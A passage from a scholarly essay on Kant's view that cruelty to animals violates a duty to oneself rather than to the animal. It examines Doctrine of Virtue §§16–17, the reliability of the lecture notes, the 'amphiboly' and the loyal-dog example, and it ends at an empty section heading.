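# Kant's indirect duties regarding animals, and the model of duties owed only "with regard to" a being

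## Kant's texts on animals and the distinctions they rest on

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the Prussian philosopher who based his ethics on duty and respect for persons, held that human beings have no duties to animals. He thought cruelty to animals was still wrong because the cruel person violates a duty to himself.

Kant objected to beating a horse but denied that the beating wrongs the horse, whereas most people who object to it think that it does. His objections went much further than his theory would suggest. Korsgaard (2004), in *Fellow Creatures*, collects them. Kant held that people may kill animals only quickly and painlessly, and not for mere sport. They may put animals to work, but not past their strength, and should be grateful for the work. He also told his students that the philosopher Leibniz carefully put a worm back on its leaf after studying it, though on Kant's theory Leibniz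 owed the worm nothing. Müller (2022), in *Kantianism for Animals*, says that Kant can be described as an intellectual ancestor of the animal rights movement, but admits that the description is selective.

Kant had an account of why we have duties regarding animals and why these duties seem to be owed to the animals when they are not, though his instincts may also have been kinder than his system allowed. The account rests on a few short texts, which differ greatly in authority, and on some technical distinctions.

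### The texts and how far to trust them

Kant's most authoritative text on animals is §§16 and 17 of the Doctrine of Virtue, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The two sections take up about two pages (6:442–443, by volume and page of the standard German edition). Kant says there that a human being has duties only to human beings, since a duty to someone is a constraint that person's will places on the agent. He then explains how to understand our apparent duties to minerals, plants and animals. *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (Baranzke 2004) notes that §17 is the only text on the ethics of treating animals that Kant himself published.

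Kant's other published remarks are more about what animals are than how to treat them. The *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) divides beings into persons and things (4:428). "Conjectures on the Beginning of Human History" (1786) retells Genesis as a history of reason, and in it the first man tells a sheep that nature gave it its pelt for his use and not for its own (8:114). In the *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant writes that a being who can think "I" is a person, and so differs entirely in rank from things such as irrational animals, with which one may do as one likes (7:127). Taken alone, that last phrase contradicts what he had published a year earlier. The charitable reading is that animals have no claim against what people do to them, which leaves room for a duty to oneself not to mistreat them.

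The rest comes from students' notes on Kant's ethics lectures, and two sets matter here. Georg Ludwig Collins owned the better known one, which has a section on animals (27:458–460). Its title page gives the winter of 1784/85, which would make the lecture contemporary with the *Groundwork*. Kant in the Classroom's *Moral Philosophy Notes* explains why the date misleads. Collins did study in Königsberg that winter, but his text is one of thirteen manuscripts descended from a lost set of notes on a course given between 1774 and 1777. Collins probably bought his copy and annotated it. The lecture on animals is therefore some ten years older than the *Groundwork* and twenty years older than §17. Wilhelm Krauß, who compared the manuscripts in 1926, ranked Collins among the least reliable of the group and judged from the mistakes that the copyists were uneducated. Many English readers know the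 same lecture from Louis Infield's translation, *Lectures on Ethics* (1930), which is based on another manuscript from the group that Krauß thought no better.

Johann Friedrich Vigilantius, who took the other set of notes, was a lawyer in his thirties, Kant's legal adviser and a regular guest at his table. He attended the course of 1793/94, in which Kant worked through themes of the book he would publish in 1797. Krauß considered these notes the most valuable of those he examined. They record the remark that tormenting animals, or treating them "without love", is demeaning to ourselves (27:710). The original disappeared near the end of the Second World War, and scholars now depend on a copy from the late nineteenth century.

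Even good notes carry less weight than the book, because Kant neither wrote nor approved them. Kant in the Classroom's *Reliability of the Notes* gives several reasons for caution. New students at Königsberg were sixteen on average. Kant complained in a letter of 1778 that the most thorough note-takers could seldom tell what was important. Hired copyists, who had almost certainly never attended his lectures, then made copies to sell and added more mistakes. Denis and Sensen (2015), in *Kant's Lectures on Ethics*, add that the students seem to have written most of the notes at home after the lecture. Still, Kant went to some trouble to get copies for his acquaintances, so he cannot have thought them worthless. It is sensible to use the notes to supplement the published text and to follow the book where the two conflict.

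The Prussian government required professors to teach from a textbook, and for ethics Kant used two by Alexander Gottlieb Baumgarten. Bacin (2015), in *Kant's Lectures on Ethics and Baumgarten's Moral Philosophy*, argues that the lecture notes are therefore comments on a handbook and make full sense only when read beside it, since Kant often contradicts Baumgarten without saying so. Baumgarten's *Ethica philosophica* treats duties to non-human beings (§§391–399) as a branch of our duties to others. The heading of Kant's lecture on animals, "Duties to Animals and Spirits", follows Baumgarten's plan and does not express Kant's own view, since he begins the lecture by denying that we have any direct duties to animals.

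Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, observes that Kant's lectures base the duties regarding animals on what we owe to other people, while the book of 1797 bases them on what each of us owes to himself. The phrase "demeaning to ourselves" from 1793/94 would fit a change of mind in between, though one phrase in a listener's notes is weak evidence. Camenzind also holds that the common objection that Kant's argument depends on shaky psychology applies only to the lectures. This seems too generous, because Kant still claims in the book that cruelty dulls a feeling useful to morality, which is a psychological claim no matter who is owed the duty.

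### Persons and things

Kant says in the *Groundwork* that rational beings are persons and exist as ends in themselves, while beings without reason are things and have "only a relative worth, as means". He calls what makes someone a person "humanity". He means rational nature, the capacity to set ends by reason and to act on moral law, rather than membership of the human species. A rational creature from another planet would therefore have humanity. Korsgaard thinks that only human beings have it on this planet, but she allows that some other species might turn out to have it and says that nobody can settle the matter a priori.

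Korsgaard distinguishes rationality from intelligence. A puppy that has met a porcupine learns to keep away from porcupines, and she counts this as intelligence. But on her account, the puppy does not notice that it is afraid, notice that the fear inclines it to run, or ask whether it ought to. A rational being can ask herself that question and act on the answer. Kant requires even more for dignity. In §11 of the Doctrine of Virtue, he writes that the mere ability to set oneself ends gives a human being only a price, as the other animals have a price. A human being has dignity, a worth above any price, only as a subject of moral reason.

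The *Groundwork* sentence about things does not mention animals. Broadie and Pybus (1974), in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, supply the missing step. Kant holds that the only rational nature we are acquainted with is found in man. Since we are also acquainted with animals, he cannot regard their nature as rational, so animals must be things. Broadie and Pybus find this confirmed in §16, and Kant says it outright in the *Anthropology*.

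"Thing" here is a term from Roman law and implies nothing about an animal's inner life. Kant rejected Descartes's view that animals are machines. Baranzke points out that §17 describes them as having sensation and choice, so a dog can be a thing in Kant's sense and still suffer.

In practice, persons and things differ in how one may use them. It is permissible to use a person as a means, as a passenger uses a cab driver to get to the airport. To use someone as a *mere* means, as Korsgaard reads Kant, is to use her in a way to which she could not possibly consent. A man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep does this to the lender, who cannot agree to a transaction whose real nature he has hidden from her. Treating someone as an end also involves giving her some help with her own projects when she needs it. A thing is not itself a source of such limits, so any limits on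 what someone may do to it must come from somewhere else.

### Kinds of duty

Kant classifies duties both by how much discretion they leave the agent and by who is owed them, so duties to oneself and duties to others can each be perfect or imperfect. A perfect duty rules out a definite kind of act and leaves no discretion. An imperfect duty requires the agent to adopt an end, such as the happiness of others, but leaves him some discretion over whom to help, how, and how much. Someone who makes a false promise violates a perfect duty to another person, and someone who never helps anyone in need fails in an imperfect duty to others. Grovelling before a patron violates a perfect duty to oneself, because it gives up the self-respect that a person must keep. Letting all of one's talents go to waste neglects an imperfect duty to oneself.

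Kant argues in the Doctrine of Virtue (6:417–418) that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, because other people can bind me only through a law that I also impose on myself through my own reason.

Kant also separates duties of right, which outside legislation can impose, from duties of virtue, which it cannot, because they concern the ends a person adopts. He places the prohibition on cruelty to animals among the duties of virtue, specifically the perfect duties to oneself. Baranzke puts much weight on this placement, arguing that Kant would have put the rule with the duties to others if it existed to protect other people, and with the imperfect duties if its point were self-improvement. The placement shows that he thought the prohibition strict, but it is weaker evidence of the reason behind it, since he says in §17 that cruelty dulls a feeling that is useful "in one's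 relations with other people".

The most important distinction in these texts is between a duty *to* a being and a duty *with regard to* a being. Suppose a woman promises her neighbour to water his tomatoes while he is away. She has a duty with regard to the tomatoes, but she owes it to the neighbour. If she lets them die, she wrongs him, and nobody would say that she wrongs the tomatoes. Kant thinks that the duty not to torment a dog has the same form, except that the person who has the duty owes it to himself. Baranzke traces the terminology to the natural lawyers Samuel Pufendorf and Christian Thomasius in the seventeenth century, and by Kant's time it had entered the common German encyclopedias.

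The word "indirect" causes more trouble because it has two meanings. In present-day animal ethics, an indirect duty is one owed to someone other than its main beneficiary, as the watering is owed to the neighbour. Kant usually uses the term for something that is a means to fulfilling a duty but not a duty itself. In §35 of the Doctrine of Virtue, for instance, he says that we have an indirect duty to cultivate our natural compassion, because it helps us do what we are already bound to do for others. The duty to refrain from cruelty to animals is indirect in the modern sense, but it is still a real and strict duty, which the agent owes to himself.

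### The older tradition

Long before Kant, others had condemned cruelty to animals without granting that animals have a claim to better treatment. The twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides wrote in the *Guide of the Perplexed* that the commandment against causing animals pain serves to perfect human beings by keeping them from acquiring habits of cruelty. In the following century, Thomas Aquinas explained the biblical rules similarly in his *Summa contra Gentiles*, arguing that a man who is cruel to beasts may go on to be cruel to people, and that an injury to an animal may also be a loss to its owner. Augustine, whom Baranzke quotes, took a harsher view. He recognized from their cries that dying animals feel pain, but concluded that this pain was nothing to us, since a beast has no rational soul and so shares no common nature with us.

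Kant made two changes to this inheritance. One concerns who is owed the duty. Thomasius had taught that we owe our duties regarding animals to God, and Baumgarten put duties to God first in his system. Kant, as Bacin shows, came to reject the idea that there are any duties to God. That left duties to other people and to oneself, and in 1797 he classed duties regarding animals as duties to oneself. As Camenzind notes, this makes it wrong to torture an animal even if it belongs to nobody and no third party would be worse off, a case that Aquinas's reasons don't cover. Maimonides comes much closer to Kant because he is concerned with the character of the person who is cruel, but he bases the rule on God's command, while Kant holds that the agent binds himself.

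Kant also added an explanation of why nearly everyone feels that they owe something to the animal itself. He called this error an "amphiboly", a confusion between two kinds of thing. People mistake a duty to themselves for a duty to the animal because the duty concerns the animal. He thought they make the same mistake about God, and in §18, directly after discussing animals, he argues that the duty to have a religion is also a duty human beings owe to themselves.

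## What it takes for a duty to be owed to someone

To show that the feeling of owing something to a dog is a mistake, Kant has to show that nobody can owe a dog anything. He argues for this in a few sentences of §16 of the Doctrine of Virtue (6:442). The argument does not depend on how much animals suffer or on anything Kant says about the psychology of cruelty, including his claim that cruelty makes people worse.

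### The argument of §16

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A duty to a subject is moral constraint by that subject's will. Kant calls this constraint necessitation.
2. Only a person has a will that can constrain others morally, so the subject must be a person.
3. The person must also be "given as an object of experience", because the agent has to serve the ends of that person's will, and only two beings that both exist can stand in such a relation.
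4. Experience acquaints us with no beings except humans who can place others under obligation or be under obligation themselves.
5. Therefore human beings have duties only to human beings, meaning themselves and one another.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which is more plausible than it looks. Suppose a man owes his sister a hundred euros. She can insist on payment, give him more time or cancel the debt, and if he never pays, she can forgive him. Their brother can't do any of this on her behalf, however much he cares about the money. Müller makes a similar point about pain, which only the person who will feel it can consent to, and for which whoever inflicts it must apologize to her in particular. So saying that a duty is owed to someone seems to mean, in part, that her will has some authority over it. A horse can resist being whipped, but it can't release its owner from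 a duty not to whip it.

Müller notes that Kant never explains what the constraint consists in, and the remark about serving the other person's ends is the nearest he comes in §16. It is also not obvious why we can have duties only to beings that can have duties themselves. Baranzke traces this requirement to a symmetry that Kant sees between duties and rights. A dog barking for its dinner and a mugger with a knife both put pressure on someone, but for Kant neither creates a moral claim just by wanting something. A claim is moral only if it rests on a law that holds for both parties, and a dog can't act on a law.

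The requirement excludes human bodies as well as animals. Baranzke quotes Kant's remark that it is inconceivable to have a duty to a body, "even to a human body". A surgeon who sets a broken leg owes his care to the patient, not to the leg. Baranzke concludes that Kant is not favouring the human species, because he treats people's bodily needs much like the needs of animals, as things an agent must take into account but that cannot bind him. This is right about hunger and pain as such, but a large difference remains between a hungry man and a hungry dog, because only the man has a will that can bind others to help him.

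Infants and people with severe brain damage are harder for Kant to accommodate, since a newborn can't hold anybody to a law. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, suggests that we treat infants well for the sake of the reason they are beginning to develop. He accepts that human beings who will never gain or regain full autonomy should probably have the same moral status as animals. Baranzke instead reads Kant as presuming moral personality in every human being, whether or not their behavior ever shows it. This presumption protects every human, but it is hard to see what, apart from species, could justify making it for a human who will never reason and not for a dog.

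### Which beings fail, and why

Kant names five kinds of being to which people might think they have duties. Each of them fails one of the two conditions.

| Being | Is it a person? | Do we meet it in experience? | What Kant thinks we must do regarding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | No | Yes | Not destroy beautiful ones wantonly |
| Plants | No | Yes | Not destroy beautiful ones wantonly |
| Animals | No | Yes | Avoid cruelty and overwork, and be grateful for long service |
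| Angels | Yes | No | Nothing that he mentions |
| God | Yes | No | Regard all duties as if God had commanded them |

Kant notes that animals have sensation and choice, which minerals and plants lack, but he holds that the nature of all three rules out our owing them duties. We owe no duties to an angel only because we have never met one, and the same is true of a rational inhabitant of another planet. We would owe duties to that inhabitant from first contact.

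God's case complicates the idea that only a being who can have duties can impose them. In the Doctrine of Right, the first part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes God as a being with rights and no duties (6:241). He excludes God from philosophical ethics there because God is not an object of possible experience, and he does not cite God's lack of duties as a reason. So he cannot have thought that every being who imposes duties must also have them. A dog cannot impose duties because it has no access to moral law at all.

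The experience condition also raises a difficulty about human beings. Wilson stresses that, for Kant, direct duties rest on a capacity for freedom that nobody can verify empirically. If being "given" in experience required that we observe what makes someone a person, nobody would qualify. Kant must mean only that we meet the being in experience and have some reason to regard it as a person. Baranzke calls this a moral assumption. Each agent knows obligation from his own case and extends it to other human beings. Broadie and Pybus, in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, ask what criterion we then use to decide that only humans are rational, and they find that Kant merely assumes the answer. He could therefore be wrong about premise 4 without being wrong about what it takes to be owed a duty.

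### Sharing a law with others and with oneself

One person's will can constrain another person under a moral law only if the two share that law, and it is not obvious that Kant can supply a shared law. Müller discusses a puzzle about this that the philosopher Michael Thompson raised in 2004. The Lombards have their own legal system, and across the Alps another people, the Schlombards, have developed the same language and laws by coincidence. When a Lombard and a Schlombard meet on a mountain pass and sign a contract, it binds neither of them, because neither is subject to the other's law. Kantian agents seem to be in the same position. Each gives himself the moral law through his own reason, so each has a separate law, even though the content is identical. If so, other people are only occasions for an agent to fulfil his duties, and he does not owe the duties to them.

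Kantians have tried several replies, none of which satisfies Müller. Stephen Darwall says the moral law arises from people's practice of holding one another to account. This gives them a common law, but it abandons Kant's view that each person's own reason binds him. Fanselow points out that agents work out their specific duties from facts about a world they share. Müller answers that the Lombard and the Schlombard share a mountain pass and a piece of parchment and still have no contract. Palatnik argues that we can't recognize anyone as a reasoner without seeing him as subject to our own law. This explains why we think we have duties to him, but it doesn't establish whether we do. Thompson himself allows Kant one reply, that pure reason is a single thing present in everyone, but he finds the metaphysics alarming.

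The analogy may be unfair to Kant. Lombard law binds Lombards because of where it came from, whereas Kant thinks the moral law binds because any rational will has to accept it. In that respect it is more like arithmetic, which two strangers can rely on together without having learned it from the same teacher. But arithmetic doesn't imply that the strangers owe each other anything, so the comparison resolves only half of the puzzle. Müller would drop the requirement of a shared law, which would remove Kant's ground for excluding animals, but Arthur Ripstein and Sergio Tenenbaum defend Kant's view that the source of the constraint determines who is owed the duty.

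The conclusion of §16 also covers duties to oneself, and Kant saw that these look absurd. Someone who is owed a duty can always release the person who owes it. If they are the same person, he can release himself whenever he likes, and then it is hard to see how he was ever under an obligation. Kant answers (6:417–418) that we can think of a human being both as a natural being with reason, who is under the obligation, and as a free moral being, who imposes it. Baranzke compares this to a contract with oneself and finds the same idea in the ordinary phrase "I owe it to myself".

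Dividing a man into two selves doesn't obviously help if either self can cancel the duty, so the reply works better if the free self can't. Kant seems to think it can't, because although a man can decide not to collect a debt, he can't decide that reason no longer requires honesty of him. But then the recipient of a duty to oneself lacks the power to cancel it, and that power made the sister in the earlier example look like the recipient of the debt. It also helped make premise 1 plausible, so Kant needs to explain why the free self lacks it.

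Broadie and Pybus give duties to oneself an even larger role. They argue that anyone who uses another person merely as a means also fails to do justice to his own rational nature, so every breach of a duty to others is also a breach of a duty to oneself. The reverse does not hold, since a person who commits suicide may wrong nobody else. If they are right, we should be able to show that anyone who does wrong regarding an animal has wronged himself, without mentioning other people. They think Kant missed this, because he still appeals to other people in some places.

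### Two meanings of "indirect duty"

Given the conclusion of §16, a duty about how to treat a dog must be owed to a human being, unless some duties are not owed to a person, as the Kant scholar Allen Wood holds. A duty about the dog that is owed to a human is indirect in the modern sense. If it is also indirect in Kant's usual sense, meaning that it is only a means to fulfilling some other duty, it may not be a real duty at all.

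Müller takes the modern sense of indirect duty from the animal rights philosopher Tom Regan. He illustrates it with a babysitter who has promised a parent to look after a child. She owes it to the parent to keep her promise, but the child benefits. The comparison with animals is imperfect, because a babysitter who hits the child wrongs the child as well as the parent. Timmermann, who considers a similar case, adds that the sitter took on her duty voluntarily, while duties regarding animals bind people who never agreed to them.

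Broadie and Pybus give the example of someone who borrows a book from a friend on the understanding that it will come back undamaged, and so has a duty with regard to the book. They derive this duty from the principle that whoever wills an end wills the means. Someone who intends to treat the lender as he should must also intend what this requires, including looking after the book. So a duty regarding a means always comes from a prior duty to a person. The book fits Kant's view of animals better than the child does in one respect, since nobody can wrong a book. But a book can't be badly off, and the duty not to torment a dog is at least partly about what happens to the dog.

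Timmermann illustrates Kant's usual sense of "indirect duty" with a debt. Someone owes a friend money and can repay it only by cheque, so he has an indirect duty to write one. If he also has the cash on him, his indirect duty is only to pay one way or the other. Settling the debt is morally good, but there is nothing good about writing a cheque as such. Timmermann adds that the cheque should not appear in the man's maxim, the principle on which he acts, because it is only the means that circumstances have given him. Kant's own examples include promoting one's happiness and acquiring wealth. An unhappy person is more easily tempted to neglect his duties, so he has reason to avoid misery even though being happy is not itself a duty.

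A duty can be indirect in one of these senses without being indirect in the other. The babysitter owes the parent what she promised, to look after the child, so her duty is not just a means to some further duty. The duty to look after one's own happiness is a means to doing one's other duties, but it is owed to the person who benefits.

Müller says that the duty to cultivate sympathy for animals is indirect in both senses, and doubly indirect in Kant's. People should cultivate sympathy in order to act on it, and they should act on it in order to promote the happiness of other people, which is a direct duty. Maintaining one's own moral capacities, however, is a duty to oneself.

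Kant's wording is not much help. When Kant writes in §17 that gratitude to an old horse "belongs indirectly" to our duty, Müller thinks he means this in something like the modern sense, although his usual phrase "indirect duty" has the other sense. The lecture notes are even less helpful. Timmermann points out that the Collins text refers to duties "to" animals where Kant should have said "regarding" them, and describes these as indirect duties to humanity. By Kant's own terminology, they are direct duties to oneself.

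Timmermann concludes that Kant's indirect duties are duties "only in a manner of speaking". He is arguing against Onora O'Neill, who calls them "real duties that bind all who are capable of having duties", and Lara Denis, who calls duties regarding animals "genuine, well-grounded Kantian duties". On his account, the real duty is to care for one's moral capacities, and treating animals decently is a means of fulfilling it, as the cheque is a means of paying the debt. He thinks that if neglecting animals did our moral capacities no harm, we would have no duty to treat them well.

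The two sides disagree less than they seem to. When the debtor has no cash, he must write the cheque, and he does wrong if he refuses, although the wrong consists in leaving the debt unpaid. Similarly, O'Neill and Denis can say that a man who tortures a dog breaks a real duty, and Timmermann can say that this duty is, properly described, a duty to look after his own character. They disagree about a man who could torture a dog without any effect on himself. On Timmermann's reading he has no duty to stop, and anyone who thinks he has one needs another ground for it. Kant's text gives O'Neill and Denis some support, because he writes that cruelty itself is opposed to a person's duty to himself and uses the word "indirectly" only for gratitude. But he immediately gives as his reason that cruelty dulls sympathy, which is the kind of reason one would expect on Timmermann's account.

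Broadie and Pybus object more strongly that Kant's indirect duties are not duties in his sense at all and that the name gives them "a spurious moral legitimacy". They argue that Kant derives duty from rationality as such, while the effect of cruelty on sympathy is just a fact about human psychology. But this argument would also rule out a duty Kant accepts, the duty to oneself not to get drunk, because that duty depends on what alcohol does to human beings. A general duty to preserve one's capacity for moral action can come from reason even if we need experience to find out what damages that capacity.

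### The amphiboly

On Kant's theory, people who feel that they owe something to a dog are only partly mistaken. On Müller's account of the amphiboly, they are right about the content of the duty, which is to treat the animal with sympathy and gratitude, but wrong about its form, because they mistake who is owed it. He thinks the error must survive reflection. Someone who accepts Kant's theory will probably still feel that he owes his old dog a walk, just as two equal lines can still look unequal after being measured.

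Timmermann draws a useful comparison with lying. Except in self-deception, a liar needs somebody else to lie to. Yet Kant regards truthfulness as primarily a duty to oneself, and thinks that only a minority of lies violate the other person's rights. If he is right, the person toward whom we act need not be the person to whom we owe the duty. The comparison will persuade few people who aren't already Kantians, since most of us think that a liar wrongs the person he deceives.

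Kant had already used the word "amphiboly" in an appendix to the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). There, beginning at B316, he criticizes Leibniz for comparing things by means of concepts alone, without asking whether we know them through the senses or through pure thought. Leibniz held that two things with all the same inner properties must be one thing. Kant replies that two drops of water may match in every inner property, so that a pure concept could not distinguish them, but we can see that they are in different places, so there are two. Leibniz had treated objects of the senses as if they were objects of pure understanding. Kant calls this mistake a transcendental amphiboly, and describes it at B326 as confusing an object of pure understanding with an appearance, his term for a thing as it appears to us in experience.

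Broadie and Pybus read §16 in light of that passage. Kant thinks we can regard a human being both as an appearance and as a noumenal self, a free rational self that never appears in experience. On their technical reading, someone who believes in duties to animals is mistaken about what kind of beings animals are, because he assumes they have a noumenal self when they don't.

Müller finds this too specific. Kant does not call the amphiboly of §16 transcendental, or explain it there as a confusion of appearances with objects of pure understanding. Müller reads an amphiboly more loosely, as any confusion between different things that persists on reflection. The confusion in the *Critique* is one kind, and the moral confusion is another. On this reading, someone who thinks he owes his dog a walk may know what a dog is and be wrong only about whom he owes the walk to.

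The looser reading is better, because the section's title describes the error as taking a duty to oneself for a duty to others, which is a confusion between two duties rather than two kinds of being. Müller does not mention that the technical reading could also cover God, which counts in its favor. The confusion would then run in the opposite direction, since believers in duties to God would be treating an idea of pure reason as if it were someone they had met. Broadie and Pybus do not develop the reading this way, and it still would not easily cover crystals, since hardly anyone credits them with a hidden rational self.

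### Duties regarding God

In §18 Kant applies the same diagnosis to religion. He says that the idea of God comes entirely from our own reason, and that we use it to make sense of the order in nature and to strengthen our motive for doing right. Because we do not encounter God in experience, we could not owe him a duty unless his existence were first established through experience or revelation. We still have a duty of religion, which is to regard all duties as if they were divine commands. Timmermann describes this as a duty to believe in God, but Kant asks for less, since he says in §13 that conscience does not entitle anyone, let alone oblige him, to assume that such a being really exists.

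That section also helps explain why a duty to oneself might feel like a duty to God. Kant pictures conscience as a court. If the accused were also the judge, the prosecutor would always lose, so a person with a bad conscience has to imagine someone else as the judge. This judge must be able to see into the person's heart, have authority over all his duties, and have the power to carry out the sentence. People call such a being God. The person therefore experiences the trial as answering to someone else, even though it takes place entirely within him.

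The babysitter example doesn't fit the case of God, because God gains nothing from anyone's religion. This is one reason to distinguish a duty's recipients from its beneficiaries when reading Kant. §16 is about who can bind us, while the modern definition of an indirect duty also depends on who gains.

Müller doubts that Kant needs an amphiboly to explain religious feeling. He suggests that religious people think of God as the authority behind their duties, not as someone to whom they owe them, and Kant can account for this by letting us regard duties as divine commands. That works for the commandment not to steal, but less well for a vow. A woman who vows to God that she will make a pilgrimage seems to think she owes it to God, much as she would owe her neighbour something she had promised. Many believers would say the same about gratitude and worship. Kant therefore has a feeling of obligation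 to God to explain away, and it is probably stronger than anything people feel towards crystals and flowers. Müller reasonably doubts that people feel obligated to those things at all.

### Can an impossible duty seem real?

Müller's main objection to the amphiboly is that it conflicts with the argument it is supposed to support. According to Broadie and Pybus, Kant means that direct duties to animals are logically impossible. If a duty to someone is constraint by that being's will under a shared moral law, then a duty to a being that has no access to the law is a contradiction. Yet Kant also says that it seems to people that they have such duties. Müller writes that a square can look like a trapezoid from an angle, but it cannot look like a four-sided triangle. If duties to animals are contradictory in the same way, nothing can appear to be one, and Kant has no illusion to explain.

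The objection doesn't count against the general idea of an amphiboly. A person can mistake a duty to himself for a duty to his neighbour, because duties of both kinds are possible. Müller extends the objection to God, along with plants and lifeless nature, and for God this seems to be a mistake. God fails the experience condition, and we may be unable to have a duty to someone we have never met, but such a duty isn't a contradiction in terms. Kant's remark that God's existence would first have to be established suggests that he saw it this way too.

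Müller considers two replies in the case of animals. One, which he credits to Timmermann, is that people who feel bound to a dog are thinking of it as a rational being. A duty to a rational dog involves no contradiction, and the only problem is that no such dogs exist. This reply is close to what the technical reading of the amphiboly already implies. Müller answers that it attributes an extra mistake to ordinary people, which they would deny making, and that he certainly doesn't think of animals as rational when he feels obligated to them. He is right, since a woman who carries a toad off the road and feels she owed it that isn't supposing that toads deliberate.

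The other reply is that moral feelings do not have to be coherent, so something can vaguely seem to be a duty to an animal even though the idea turns out to be incoherent when we examine it. Müller rejects this because it makes people's moral feelings look unreliable, and Kant wanted moral philosophy to strengthen trust in them.

This second reply is better than he allows. Impossible things can appear real, as in a drawing of a staircase that climbs in a circle back to its own foot. Impossible ideas can also seem true. Someone might believe that there is a largest prime number and spend years looking for it, although Euclid proved that the idea leads to a contradiction. He has the notions of a prime and of a largest one, but has not seen that they don't go together. The woman with the toad likewise has an ordinary notion of owing, not Kant's definition, so she can apply it to a toad without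 noticing any conflict. Her feelings need not be a muddle, since on Kant's view she just has not worked out everything that owing involves.

Kant's position is consistent, but Müller is right that it creates a difficulty. In the *Groundwork* (4:405), Kant explains that ordinary moral judgment goes wrong because people bend the demands of duty to suit their wishes. This can't explain why someone feels that she owes something to a toad or a carthorse, because the feeling is usually inconvenient. Kant needs another explanation of why so many people make the same error, and he looks for it in the resemblance between animal behaviour and our own.

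The contradiction arises only if premise 1 correctly describes what it is to owe someone a duty. A person who is surer that she owes the toad something than that owing always involves constraint by another's will can reject the premise and keep her belief about the toad. The amphiboly explains her feeling as an error only on the assumption that the premise is true, so it gives her no reason to accept the premise.

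## Why animals count as analogues of humanity: the case of the loyal dog

Kant told his students in the 1770s that animals are analogues of humanity, meaning that their behaviour resembles human conduct but doesn't come from reason. He used this resemblance to explain why people should treat animals well, and his main example was a dog that had grown too old to work. The resemblance also helps explain why people feel they have duties to animals, even though animals cannot place them under a duty.

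### The old dog and the old horse

In the Collins notes (27:459), Kant describes a dog that has served its master long and faithfully. Such service by a human being would be merit and would deserve a reward. The dog's service is only "an analogue of merit", but Kant says the master must still reward it by looking after the dog until it dies, because this helps him fulfil his duties to human beings. A master who has the dog shot because it can no longer earn its keep breaks no duty to the dog, since it is "incapable of judgment", but he damages his own kindly and humane qualities, which his duties to mankind require him to exercise.

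Nothing in the example suggests that the dog suffers, and Kant allows people to kill animals quickly and painlessly, so he must be objecting to the master's ingratitude. The philosopher Ursula Wolf, whose objections Sargentis discusses in *Kant on our duties regarding animals*, points out that a ban on cruelty could not produce a duty to reward the dog, because a man who kills his old dog instantly and painlessly isn't being cruel. She is right, so Kant must appeal to gratitude as well as sympathy.

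When Kant returned to the subject in §17 of the Doctrine of Virtue (6:443), he added the example of an old horse and asked for gratitude for the long service of such animals "just as if they were members of the household". Broadie and Pybus, in *Kant's Treatment of Animals*, read "just as if" as a sign that he still relied on the analogy. They are probably right, though he doesn't use the word "analogue" in §17 and says more there about sympathy with animals' pain.

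"Members of the household" translates *Hausgenossen* in Kant's *Metaphysik der Sitten*, but it sounds warmer than the German. Müller explains that *Hausgenossen* was a term for the lowest class of farm labourers, who owned no house, land or livestock and could not use the common land. Sargentis adds that such people were not full citizens in Kant's political theory, because they depended on others for their living. The law protected them, but they had no part in making it. Both scholars conclude that the comparison does nothing to raise the standing of animals. But a farm labourer is still a person, and Kant thinks we owe gratitude to any person who has done us a kindness, so the low rank of the *Hausgenossen* can't show that we owe the horse nothing. The words "just as if" come closer to showing this, since they imply that the horse is not really a member of the household.

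### What Kant thought animals are

Kant thought that animals feel, desire and have representations of the things around them. In a note in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790, 5:464), he argues against Descartes that because animals behave much as humans do, we can correctly infer that they act on representations. A representation in this broad sense can be as simple as a sensation. Fieldhouse (2004), in *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics*, adds that Kant, in his lectures on metaphysics, credited animals with a reproductive imagination, which brings back past impressions. Kant denied them understanding, the capacity to think with concepts.

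Kant had explained the difference this makes in a 1762 essay, *The False Subtlety of the Four Syllogistic Figures*. A dog can tell roast meat from bread because the two affect it differently and it responds differently, but it doesn't judge that the meat is not bread. Browning, in *Meier, Reimarus and Kant on Animal Minds*, reads Kant's remarks as a contribution to a dispute between his contemporaries G. F. Meier and H. S. Reimarus. Kant mostly sided with Reimarus but disagreed with both men about the role of judgment.

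This is presumably also what Kant means when he says the old dog is incapable of judgment. Craig, in *Rationality, Animality, and Human Nature*, considers this incapacity the crucial feature of the example because it shows that Kant's moral view of animals rests on his view of what they are. A dog can certainly feel its master's kicks, but if it can't judge that meat is not bread, it can't judge that its master has been unjust to it.

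As Müller reconstructs Kant's view, animals act on instinct. A hungry dog with food in front of it has to eat, whereas a hungry human being can hold back. Kant defines an end as an object that someone represents to himself and acts to bring about. Representing an object requires concepts, so animals have no ends in Kant's sense. An animal in heat has a feeling that makes it act as it does, but it need not be thinking about mating or the young that will result. So the loyal dog never set out to serve its master. It followed impulses that for many years led it to do what he wanted.

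Scholars disagree about how much of the world animals are aware of on Kant's account. Fieldhouse thinks that a being without concepts would not be aware of objects as such and would have at most unsorted sensations. Hutton (2021), in *Kant, Animal Minds, and Conceptualism*, notes that Kant describes some animals as "acquainted with" objects even though they lack concepts. Colin McLear, in *Kant on Animal Consciousness* (2011), also argues that Kant's account allows animals to perceive the objects around them. The example of the dog fits the view that animals perceive objects better, because a dog with only unsorted sensations could hardly become attached to one particular man, and we would have little reason to call it faithful.

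Animals resemble human beings partly because human beings are animals too. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793, 6:26–28), Kant describes three natural predispositions in human beings. Craig explains that the lowest, animality, needs no reason. It includes the drives to preserve oneself, to reproduce and look after one's young, and to live with others. Kant thinks these drives are good in themselves, although people can corrupt them into gluttony, lust and lawlessness. So when a man watches a dog guard her puppies or stay close to her master, he sees drives he knows from his own life.

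### What the analogy has to do

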